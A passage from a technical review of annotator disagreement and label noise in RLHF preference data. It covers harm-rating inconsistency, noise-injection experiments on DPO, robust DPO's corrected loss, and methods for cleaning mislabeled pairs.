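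The evidence on wording comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

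Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices to test how firmly they held them. Fifty online workers picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a new page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their pick. Workers failed to notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and some justified the rejected answer with details that appeared only in it. This fits the idea that people often form preferences while answering. But a worker in a hurry would miss the swap too, and missing it does not make the original choice wrong.

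If an annotator has no opinion, a bonus may get them to look longer, but a greeting gives them little to form an opinion about. Clearer questions are a more direct remedy when the opinion depends on how the question is worded. None of these studies shows how many of the inconsistent answers would have been consistent if people had tried harder.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens to the final labels if inconsistent annotators are left out. They grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

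$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance in random sets of } a\text{'s ratings of the same size}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means the ratings within a theme vary about as much as a random selection of ratings. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators. Each panel decided by majority vote whether a prompt was harmful, with a cut-off of 50 points. When they drew the panels only from annotators with below-median ratios, the majority label flipped for 18.6 percent of the prompts.

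This is weaker evidence of bad labels than it sounds. The filter removes half of the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones. The paper's appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when the panels came from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came from the less consistent half. So some flips probably come from using a different group of people, but the simulation did not include a random half for comparison. There was also no answer key to show whether the new labels were better.

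The ratio may not measure inconsistency very well, either. A theme like privacy can include both mild and serious requests, and an annotator who distinguishes sharply between them will have a higher ratio. The annotators with low ratios also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter makes the labels stricter. It could be removing noise or removing people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

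One of their findings bears directly on pay. The ratio varied more between themes than between annotators (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), and age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation. A handful of lazy workers would not produce this pattern, and a company could not screen for inconsistent annotators in advance.

### Strain at work

An annotator's condition might also affect the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained stress, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide all day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

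$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without strain. If strain affects 20 percent of the labels and shifts the choice by 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Like any mistake that annotators share, this shift would not average out as more labels came in.

The paper has a method but no data, and the numbers in this example are illustrative. Most of the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot that would measure the emotional style of answers from three training stages of one public model. Finding the predicted style would not show that stressed annotators had caused it. A direct test needs companies' records of what each annotator had read and for how long. So nobody knows what share of disagreement comes from strain, or whether any does. If strain proves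 important, limits on distressing material, psychological support and fair pay would make more sense than a bonus for accuracy.

### Error or information?

Researchers disagree about what to do with this variation. Some treat it as noise, for practical reasons. A model has to give some answer, and a majority label is often the best available guide. Developers also learn nothing about anyone's values from a mistaken click. Coyne accepts treating disagreement as noise when annotators stand in for a system's designers.

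Xu and colleagues argue, by contrast, that variation between people is worth preserving for its own sake, and that developers should choose annotators as carefully as survey researchers choose respondents and publish every individual label. They think better training and design can reduce errors from sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults, but admit that in practice these errors are hard to tell from legitimate variation.

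Ghafouri and colleagues call the harm ratings in the *PluriHarms* dataset unstable, while the dataset's creators see different perspectives in them. *PluriHarms* reports that both the content of a prompt and the traits of the annotator help explain the ratings, and that predictions tailored to individuals are more accurate than a consensus. These findings are compatible, because a person can be stricter than average about harm in general and still rate particular prompts erratically. Filtering out erratic annotators may therefore remove their views as well.

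Skill does not settle every disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that mental-health experts disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) describe a similar conflict between principles. When a user reports feeling tired, one annotator may care most about accuracy, another about sending the user to a doctor, and a third about not causing alarm. A developer that wants one policy can tell annotators which principle comes first, which costs less than a bonus and is more likely to work. But Buyl and colleagues found that annotators in two safety datasets often used their discretion arbitrarily, so conflicting principles don't explain every odd label.

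Coyne suggests splitting the task. Annotators could judge factual accuracy separately from tone, for example, and developers could then correct errors in the accuracy judgments while keeping the range of opinion on tone. This seems more sensible than one rule for all disagreement, because the audits found both errors and differences of taste in the same datasets.

Asking the annotators themselves would also help. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, compatible answers and different readings. They had originally given identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72 percent on every question, and most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

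None of the audits of preference data varied the annotators' pay. Yeh and colleagues relied on new annotators, Zhang and colleagues judged the causes of disagreement themselves, and Ghafouri and colleagues worked from existing ratings. We can therefore only guess how much disagreement better pay could remove. It might remove some of the visible mistakes, which affect about 5 percent of pairs, and an unknown number of careless choices that look like taste or indecision.

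## The experiment that injected noise at known rates

An audit can estimate how many labels are wrong, but not how much they harm the trained model. Measuring that harm requires training the same model repeatedly on the same answers and changing only the share of wrong labels. Gao and colleagues did this in the 2024 paper that also compiled the table of noise rates. Researchers who want to show that noise is harmful often cite its abstract's statement that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points can lower the trained model's win rate by 30 percentage points. The experiment did find that drop, but only when the labels were already close to random.

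### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues used a large model as the annotator and treated its choices as correct, because nobody knows which human labels are wrong. They trained this gold reward model, Google's 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, on human preference pairs for each of two tasks. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR data and continuing the helpfulness dialogues that Anthropic had collected.

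Gao and colleagues wanted to improve a much smaller model, T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. They first trained it to imitate about 117,000 summaries for the first task, and the replies that Anthropic's annotators had preferred for the second. The resulting model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. In each pair, they labeled the answer with the higher gold score "chosen". They then flipped a known share of these labels and trained the small model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

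The experiment covered noise rates from 5 to 50 percent in steps of five, and each training run was repeated five to ten times with different random seeds. The noise rate is the share of labels that differ from the gold reward model's choice. The same model was also used to calculate the win rate, by comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

### Three ways to flip a label

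Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and its gold score is higher by $d$. Random noise flips every label with the same probability $n$, however clear the pair is:

$$P(\text{flip}) = n$$

Stochastic noise flips close pairs more often than clear ones:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \sigma(-d/\gamma)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and γ is a temperature. The higher the temperature, the more each choice resembles a coin toss. With γ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

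Gaussian noise adds a random error, drawn from a bell curve, to each answer's score and then picks whichever answer comes out ahead. If the resulting error in the score difference has standard deviation $s$, then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-d/s)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the second and third types, the team raised the temperature or the size of the error in small steps until the share of flipped labels in a sample of 1,000 reached the target.

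The next table shows how likely a flip is on three pairs when the overall noise rate for summaries is 20 percent. It uses the paper's settings, 0.9 for γ and 1.55 for the Gaussian error. The paper defines 1.55 as the error in each score, but the table treats it as the error in the difference between two scores, because only then do the two types of noise have matching rates.

| Gold score difference | Random: chance of a flip (%) | Stochastic (%) | Gaussian (%) |
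|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (nearly tied) | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 3 (clear) | 20 | 3 | 3 |

Gao and colleagues report that all three types of noise did about equal harm at equal rates, but stochastic and Gaussian noise are almost the same, so in effect they compared only two types. It is still a little surprising that random noise didn't do more damage, because it flips many clear pairs, and a wrong label on a clear pair teaches the model to prefer a much worse answer. Random noise may not have appeared more harmful because a win rate counts a narrow win the same as an easy one, or because five to ten runs were too few to detect a small difference.

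Of the three types, random noise most resembles carelessness, because people who guess are as likely to be wrong on a clear pair as on a close one. A random noise rate of 20 percent corresponds to guessing on 40 percent of the pairs and matching the gold reward model on the rest.

Stochastic noise can arise even when annotators are careful. The paper's settings imply that at γ = 1, where annotators behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, between 20 and 25 percent of the summary labels and almost 30 percent of the dialogue labels would differ from the gold reward model's choice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a similar figure for a different simulation, in which 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model differed from the noiseless ones. The rates depend on how far apart the scores are, but close calls alone can produce a noise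 rate above 20 percent when every label favoring the lower-scoring answer counts as noise.

### How the win rate fell

More noise lowered the win rate on both tasks and with all three noise types. Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30 percent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. Even at 45 percent noise, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50 percent, where the labels contain no information, the win rate dropped below half, so training on them made the model worse.

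The experiment stopped at 50 percent noise, so the only full 10-point step above 40 percent is from 40 to 50. The 30-point drop is therefore roughly the effect of going from labels that are right 60 percent of the time to labels that are random.

There is a simple reason for this shape. If annotators flip a share $n$ of the labels at random, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by $1-2n$ of the total. That surplus is 80 percent of the labels at a noise rate of 10 percent, but only 20 percent at a noise rate of 40 percent. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that DPO's learned preferences shrink by the same factor. If $P$ is the probability that people with no flipped labels would prefer answer A, then DPO with unlimited data learns

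$$P_{\text{noisy}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2n)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A clean preference of 90 percent falls to 74 percent at a noise rate of 20 percent, and to 58 percent at 40 percent. It stays above half until the noise rate reaches 50 percent.

With limited data, a weaker preference is harder to detect. Im and Li (2025) show in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that when preferred and rejected examples are hard to tell apart, the number of pairs needed grows at least roughly in proportion to $1/(1-2n)^2$. The table applies both formulas.

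| Random noise rate (%) | Surplus of correct labels (% of all labels) | What a clean preference of 90% becomes (%) | Pairs needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| 10 | 80 | 82 | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 60 | 74 | 2.8 times |
| 30 | 40 | 66 | 6 times |
| 40 | 20 | 58 | 25 times |
| 45 | 10 | 54 | 100 times |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | No number is enough |

Raising the noise rate from 10 to 20 percent less than doubles the number of pairs needed, while raising it from 30 to 40 percent quadruples that number. A developer with plenty of data may hardly notice the first increase but lose a great deal from the second.

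Im and Li also prove that, under their assumptions about the data, the model's error stays near zero up to a noise threshold that moves closer to 50 percent as the number of pairs grows. The error rises roughly linearly close to 50 percent. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with examples that Anthropic had written to detect particular behaviours in models. Accuracy stayed high up to a higher noise rate, before a roughly linear decline, when the model's internal representations of preferred and rejected examples were farther apart. They measured how often the model preferred the right answer on new examples, not the quality of the text it wrote, so their result supports Gao and colleagues' curve only indirectly.

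### How other papers quote the result

The abstract reports the 30-point drop but doesn't mention that it occurs only above 40 percent noise. Later papers leave out this limit too. Liang and colleagues write that a 10 percent increase in the noise rate may reduce DPO's win rate by 30 percent, right after giving typical noise rates as 20 to 40 percent. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, repeat the claim as a 10 percent increase in flipping and a 30 percent decrease in performance. Both papers also write percentages where they should write percentage points, so a 10 percent increase from a noise rate of 20 percent would literally be an increase to 22 percent.

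Gao and colleagues' models still had win rates above 50 percent at a noise rate of 45 percent, so adding 10 points of noise does not always lower the win rate by 30 points. If it did, a model with a win rate of 90 percent on clean labels would fall to 30 percent at a noise rate of 20 percent. In a later experiment from *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), DPO's win rate on Anthropic's dialogues fell only from 84.5 to 79.6 percent as the injected noise rose from zero to 40 percent.

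Published agreement rates imply that annotators are wrong on about 8 to 29 percent of pairs, under the assumptions discussed earlier. If those estimates are roughly right, most preference datasets fall on the flatter part of the curve. Suppose a bonus reduced the share of pairs on which annotators guess from 40 to 20 percent. The random noise rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent, and on this curve the win rate would rise by less than 10 points. That gain might still be worth paying for, but it is much smaller than one would expect from the quoted figure.

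### Attempts to repair the damage

Gao and colleagues also tested whether developers could reduce the harm from training on noisy labels. They first tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty is called KL regularization, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A stronger penalty should make the model learn less from individual wrong labels. It generally didn't help, and in some cases, such as random noise on summaries, it made the results worse, probably because the penalty also limits what the model learns from correct labels.

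They then tried more dropout, a standard way to keep a network from memorizing its training data. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network relies less on particular connections. Higher dropout rates did significant damage.

Filtering worked better. The team calculated a confidence for each pair from the gap between the two gold scores:

$$c = \sigma(|d|)$$

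They then dropped all pairs whose confidence was below a threshold, without replacing them. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every pair, while 0.8 requires a score gap of at least 1.4 and removed more than half of the pairs. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved the win rate on both tasks at every noise rate. At a threshold of 0.99, the model did worse because too little data remained.

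The filter failed against random noise because, as the table of flip probabilities shows, random flips affect all pairs equally, so dropping close pairs doesn't change the noise rate among the rest. Stochastic and Gaussian flips mostly affect close pairs, so dropping those pairs removes many of the wrong labels. The failure also suggests that the filter's gains against these two types came from removing noise, since dropping close pairs didn't help when the noise rate stayed the same.

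When annotators guess, their wrong labels are random noise, which this filter can't remove. A developer who wants fewer of these labels has to prevent them, perhaps through pay, or find another way to detect them.

Even the successful results are hard to use, because the filter relied on the gold reward model's scores. Those scores define the correct labels in the experiment, so anyone who had them could correct every flipped label instead of dropping pairs. The filter used them only to measure how close each pair was and ignored which answer scored higher. Liang and colleagues also object that this method needs a second model, which takes more computation and may be wrong in some domains. A developer could train a reward model on the noisy labels, but its scores would reflect some of the same errors. Another option is to ask annotators how strong each preference is and drop the weakest,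 as Anthropic did. That should help when honest annotators are unsure, but a careless annotator can report a strong preference without reading either answer.

### How far the results apply

T5-Large is very small by current standards. Gao and colleagues tested only T5 models and DPO, but they expected the same pattern with other models and training methods, reasoning that the methods optimize essentially the same objective. The general shape of the curve probably carries over, because it follows from how random flips weaken the signal, but where it bends is much less certain. Im and Li found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tolerated more noise than a 3-billion-parameter one, and that a version trained as an assistant tolerated the most. Gao and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate the harm to today's models.

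On the other hand, their experiment had plenty of data. The training sets contained 93,000 entries for summaries and about 160,000 for dialogues, and each prompt yielded four pairs. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, so $13,000 buys only 10,000 pairs. With so few, the steep part of the curve could begin at a lower noise rate.

The gold reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. It learned from human labels that contain errors, and it doesn't fully reproduce those labels. The similar T5-XXL scorer that Zhao and colleagues trained on the summary data matched only about 71 percent of the human choices. Zero noise in this experiment therefore means complete agreement with the gold model, which may disagree with people on many pairs.

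Because the gold reward model both labels the data and judges the results, a trained model can win by producing whatever the gold model scores highly, including features people don't value. Length may be one of these. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training a T5-Large model with labels from a similar scorer raised the average summary length from about 24 words to 38. In their human evaluation of 100 examples, however, people's quality ratings generally followed the win rates from a model judge, and people preferred the trained model's summaries even when they compared summaries of similar length. Gao and colleagues' win rates therefore probably track quality to some extent, but a difference of a few points might mean little to a human reader.

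The noise was also simpler than real noise. Each run used only one type, while a real dataset will contain guesses, close calls and honest mistakes together. Xu, Ye and colleagues argue that the chance of a flip depends on what the annotator is reading, and they expect more flips when the answers are long, hard to follow or close in quality. Stochastic and Gaussian noise capture only the effect of closeness in quality.

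None of the three types includes mistakes that annotators share, such as the Anthropic crowdworkers' preference for dead links. In this experiment, labels are flipped independently of one another, and a correct label is always at least as likely as a wrong one, so the errors tend to cancel out. A dataset in which 10 percent of the labels are wrong because of shared mistakes could do more harm than the curve shows for 10 percent noise, at least on prompts where people tend to make those mistakes.

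## Later tests of the harm, and of repairs made after collection

Gao and colleagues trained one small model with one method and flipped each pair's label independently. Other researchers have since repeated the test on models about ten times as large, with other training methods and with flips that depend on the pair. Flipped labels did harm in most of these tests, but the amount varied enormously, partly because the researchers measured different things. Several teams also tried to repair the labels after collection. Their repairs often work well against flips the researchers added themselves, but less reliably on the labels annotators gave.

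### What flipped labels did to larger models

Three teams trained models with DPO on public preference data after flipping a known share of the labels. Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with reference answers. In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) also flipped labels at random. They reported "reward accuracy", which seems to be the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. Xu, Ye and colleagues made the flips depend on the pair and reported both ranking accuracy and win rate.

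All figures in the table are percentages. "No added flips" means the labels as published, which contain their own errors. The last column is for robust DPO, a repair that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Its derivation comes later in this section.

| Tested by | Model | Data | Measure | DPO, no added flips | DPO, 20% flipped | DPO, 40% flipped | Robust DPO, 40% flipped |
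|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | Win rate | 91 | 86 | 83 | 83 |
| | Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | Win rate | 70 | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| | Mistral-7B | TL;DR | Win rate | 63 | 57 | 50 | 53 |
| | Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | Win rate | 61 | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| | Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | Win rate | 51 | 46 | 45 | 50 |
| | Llama-2-7B | TL;DR | Win rate | 57 | 42 | 35 | 46 |
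| Kong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Golden HH | Accuracy | – | 83 | 53 | 90 |
| | phi-2 | Golden HH | Accuracy | – | 86 | 55 | 85 |
| | phi-2 | OASST1 | Accuracy | – | 63 | 52 | 45 |
| Xu, Ye and colleagues | Pythia-1B | UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 68 | 59 | 52 | 48 |
| | Pythia-1B | UltraFeedback | Win rate | 67 | 56 | 64 | 58 |
| | Pythia-1B | Golden HH | Accuracy | 99 | 84 | 59 | 57 |
| | Pythia-1B | Golden HH | Win rate | 87 | 30 | 27 | 54 |
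| | Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Win rate | – | 63 | 56 | 56 |
| | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | Win rate | – | 46 | 35 | 37 |

In the six tests by Liang and colleagues, the first 20 points of added noise lowered the win rate by 6 points on average, and the next 20 lowered it by another 4. Gao and colleagues had found a curve that gets much steeper above 40 percent, a range these tests don't cover. The first figure in the table is less reliable than the others because Liang's team took it from another group's published model.

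Accuracy fell faster in the tests by Kong and colleagues. Llama-2-7B ranked 93 percent of Golden HH pairs correctly after 10 percent of the labels had been flipped, but only 53 percent after 40 percent had, which is barely better than chance even though most of the labels were still right. DPO would have kept the correct order with unlimited data, but there were only about 12,000 training pairs, few enough for a large model to memorize individual wrong labels. Liang and colleagues saw something similar on summaries, where a second or third pass over noisy data generally made DPO worse.

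The training method matters too. When Kong and colleagues used PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, the reward model's accuracy fell only from 97 to 86 percent over the same range. They did not compare the quality of the answers the two methods produced.

The largest drop in the table comes from flips that depend on the pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues calculated a flip probability for each pair from features such as answer length, and flipped the label whenever that probability passed a threshold. The same kinds of pairs were therefore wrong every time, as happens when annotators share a mistake. On Golden HH, flipping 10 percent of the labels this way cut Pythia-1B's win rate from 87 to 34 percent. This effect is larger than any Gao and colleagues found, at a noise rate that many real datasets probably reach. But the result comes from one small model on one dataset, and the team didn't run random flips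 for comparison, so the pattern of the flips may not fully explain the drop.

In that same run, ranking accuracy fell only from 99 to 94 percent. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, accuracy declined steadily to 52 percent while the win rate dipped and then recovered to 64 percent, so neither measure can safely substitute for the other.

### Why some tests found little harm

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the models kept 79 to 95 percent of their best accuracy, and the researchers call all four datasets extremely noise invariant.

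Those percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because a model that guesses gets half the pairs right. If a reward model starts at 70 percent accuracy and keeps 93 percent of it, it scores 65 percent and has lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps only 79 percent of its accuracy, it has lost nearly three quarters of that advantage.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the loss of confidence that random flips cause. As Shen and colleagues added noise, their models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent. This could matter in the next step of RLHF, which balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If all the reward differences shrink, the same penalty keeps the language model closer to the starting model. The team did not train any language models against these reward models, so the experiment can't show how much worse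 the answers would have been.

Wu found that swapping 10 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dialogues lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one point. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16 percent of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa, a small model, and when 33 percent were swapped for the larger Gemma-2-2B. The correlation between score and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss a growing bias towards long answers.

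Ranking also survived a good deal of noise in a test on a somewhat larger model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model after replacing some of its labels with random ones. The model scored 80 percent on a standard benchmark with a quarter of the labels random, 76 percent with half random and 53 percent with all of them random. Many of the replacement labels were still right because they were random rather than flipped.

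Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, went further and reported no correlation between the quality of preference data and the performance of DPO. They trained Zephyr-7B on 5,240 pairs and had GPT-4 grade its answers to the MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10. With human labels, the model scored 6.72 with none flipped, 6.70 with half flipped and 6.58 with three quarters flipped.

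However, the starting model had scored 6.75, and training on the unflipped labels had not improved it, so there was no gain for the noise to reduce. Flipping three quarters of the labels should teach a model the opposite of what people want. If that hardly changes the score, the model has probably learned little from the labels.

The appendix to the same paper has results from two larger datasets, and there the link appears.

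| Labels flipped (%) | UltraFeedback, 61,000 pairs | Stanford Human Preferences, 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.23 | 6.44 |
| 5 | 6.87 | 6.45 |
| 20 or 25 (the paper gives both) | 6.69 | 6.27 |
| 50 | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| 75 | 5.93 | 5.66 |

On UltraFeedback, where training did help, flipping 5 percent of the labels erased three quarters of the gain over the starting model. MT-Bench is small, so a difference of a tenth of a point means little, but the decline is steady. The paper's main conclusion applies only to one small dataset and the settings used with it.

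### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Robust DPO changes the training loss so that the effects of randomly flipped labels cancel out on average. The same method works for any loss that depends on which answer the label favours, including the loss for a reward model.

Suppose A is the correct choice. Write $a$ for the ordinary loss when the label says A, and $b$ for the loss when it says B. If a share $e$ of labels are flipped at random, ordinary training minimises $(1-e)a + eb$ on average. The second term is the damage. To remove it, robust DPO gives each pair a new loss that combines the loss for the given label with the loss for the reversed one:

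$$\text{corrected loss} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{given label}) - e\,\ell(\text{reversed label})}{1-2e}$$

With probability $1-e$ the annotator's label is A, and the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)a - eb}{1-2e}$$

With probability $e$ the label is B, and the two losses change places:

$$\frac{(1-e)b - ea}{1-2e}$$

The average multiplies each result by its probability and adds them:

$$\frac{(1-e)^2a - e(1-e)b + e(1-e)b - e^2a}{1-2e}$$

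The two terms in $b$ cancel, leaving $a$ times $(1-e)^2 - e^2$. That factor equals $1-2e$, so the fraction reduces to $a$. On average, the corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones.

At a flip rate of $e = 0.2$, the correction gives the loss on the given label a weight of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the loss on the reversed label a weight of −0.33. Suppose A is the correct label and the model scores A higher than B by 1. The uncorrected loss is then $a = 0.313$ if the label is A and $b = 1.313$ if it is B. The corrected loss is −0.020 for a correct label and 1.647 for a flipped one. Four correct labels and one flipped one have an average corrected loss of 0.313, which is the clean loss. Without the correction, the average would be 0.513.

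The price is that individual losses swing more widely. The two possible values of the corrected loss differ by $(b-a)/(1-2e)$, so their variance is

$$\frac{e(1-e)(b-a)^2}{(1-2e)^2}$$

As $e$ approaches one half, the denominator goes to zero and the variance grows without limit. The table continues the example with a score difference of 1.

| Flip rate $e$ | Weight on given label | Weight on reversed label | Standard deviation of the corrected loss |
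|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 2.45 |
| 0.45 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 4.97 |

The correction removes the bias but adds no information. When label noise rises from 20 to 40 percent, the standard deviation becomes 3.7 times as large, so a developer needs about 13 times as many pairs to average it out.

The correction causes another problem when data is limited. Xu, Ye and colleagues show that it adds the same amount, $e/(1-2e)$, to the weight of every update. In ordinary DPO, that weight approaches zero as the model fits a label more strongly. With the correction, it never falls below $e/(1-2e)$, even if the label is wrong. This does no harm when correct labels on similar pairs outnumber the wrong ones, but a large model that fits each pair separately can keep fitting the wrong labels.

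Robust DPO has had mixed results. With 40 percent random flips on Golden HH, it raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 53 to 90 percent, but on OASST1 it did worse than plain DPO. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it beat plain DPO in all six comparisons at 40 percent noise, by between half a point and 11 points, but did worse in all six without added flips. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that robust DPO slowed the decline in performance on a safety dataset, though performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates.

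Developers also have to know $e$, and published advice differs widely. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), says that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39 percent noise in Anthropic's dialogues. The audit of six sources of unreliability found plain mistakes in about 5 percent of pairs in the same data. The reversed label would get a weight of −0.06 if $e$ were 0.05 and −1.77 if it were 0.39. If $e$ is set too high, the expected loss has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

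A single flip rate also can't describe errors that cluster on certain pairs. When most annotators make the same mistake on a pair, its true flip rate is above one half, and the correction pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer.

### Finding the wrong labels

Other repairs identify labels that are likely to be wrong. During language model training, Xu, Ye and colleagues use each pair's features to estimate the probability that its label was flipped. With 40 percent of labels flipped, this raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 56 to 69 percent and that of Mistral-7B from 35 to 59 percent. The test favoured the repair because the team had generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the repair uses and some of the same features. On UltraFeedback without added flips, Pythia-1B won 67 percent of comparisons with or without the repair.

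ROPO, the method from Liang and colleagues, gives less weight to pairs on which the model strongly disagrees with the label, then drops the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss. It does this without estimating an error rate. For the dropped prompts, it generates new answers and treats them as worse than the original ones. With 40 percent of labels flipped, it reached 88 percent on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, against 83 for plain DPO. On summaries it scored 79 percent with Llama-2-7B, against 35.

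ROPO also beat DPO on summaries by 16 to 22 points even when no label flips were added. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels were very noisy, but the extra training answers could explain the gap equally well. In their test of ROPO's components on UltraFeedback, the new loss and the filter without the extra answers scored 89 percent on the original labels, slightly below plain DPO.

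The filter also makes many mistakes. In one test on summaries, 60 percent of the pairs it singled out had flipped labels, but the other 40 percent were good data. The noise-resistant part of the loss also captures only which answer most people prefer, so it turns a 60–40 split into certainty, which is bad if the split reflects real differences of taste. The team keeps some of the ordinary DPO loss partly for this reason.

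Kong and colleagues train a copy of the model on a small set of pairs with trusted labels, then measure how poorly the copy predicts the text of each answer in the noisy data. A label is suspect if the copy predicts the chosen answer much worse than the rejected one. The method adds the clearest cases to the trusted set, repeats the process, and finally flips the suspect labels. At 40 percent noise, Llama-2-7B reached 81 percent accuracy on Golden HH with ten trusted pairs, 95 percent with 50 and 96 percent with 200, compared with 53 percent for plain DPO. Golden HH is an easy case because its chosen and rejected answers come from clearly different sources, but phi-2 also improved from 52 to 68 percent on OASST1.

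In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on real labels from Anthropic's dialogues and averaged the models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative gap, meaning that the rejected answer scored higher on average. The researchers then sorted the validation pairs by gap and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with only 16 percent of the original labels in the group with the most negative gaps, 54 percent where the gap was near zero and 96 percent in the group with the largest positive gaps. The score gap therefore identifies many labels that GPT-4 also disagrees with, but it gives almost no guidance on close pairs.

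### Thirteen cleaning methods on real labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data on four datasets, without adding label flips to them. The labels came from people, language models or both. For each method, they trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO, and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged the answers to 200 prompts, and a reward model not used in the cleaning also scored the answers.

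Two of the methods ask GPT-4o which labels are wrong. Six use reward models, either trained on the dataset or taken from a committee of six public models. The other five use rules of thumb, such as keeping prompts that cover many topics. The table gives the average reward for some of the methods, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
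|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of the committee disputes | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels of those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee disputed gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. GPT-4o rated the resulting model's answers at least as good as the original model's on 65 to 77 percent of prompts. Most other methods were unreliable. Of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, 30 lowered the average reward.

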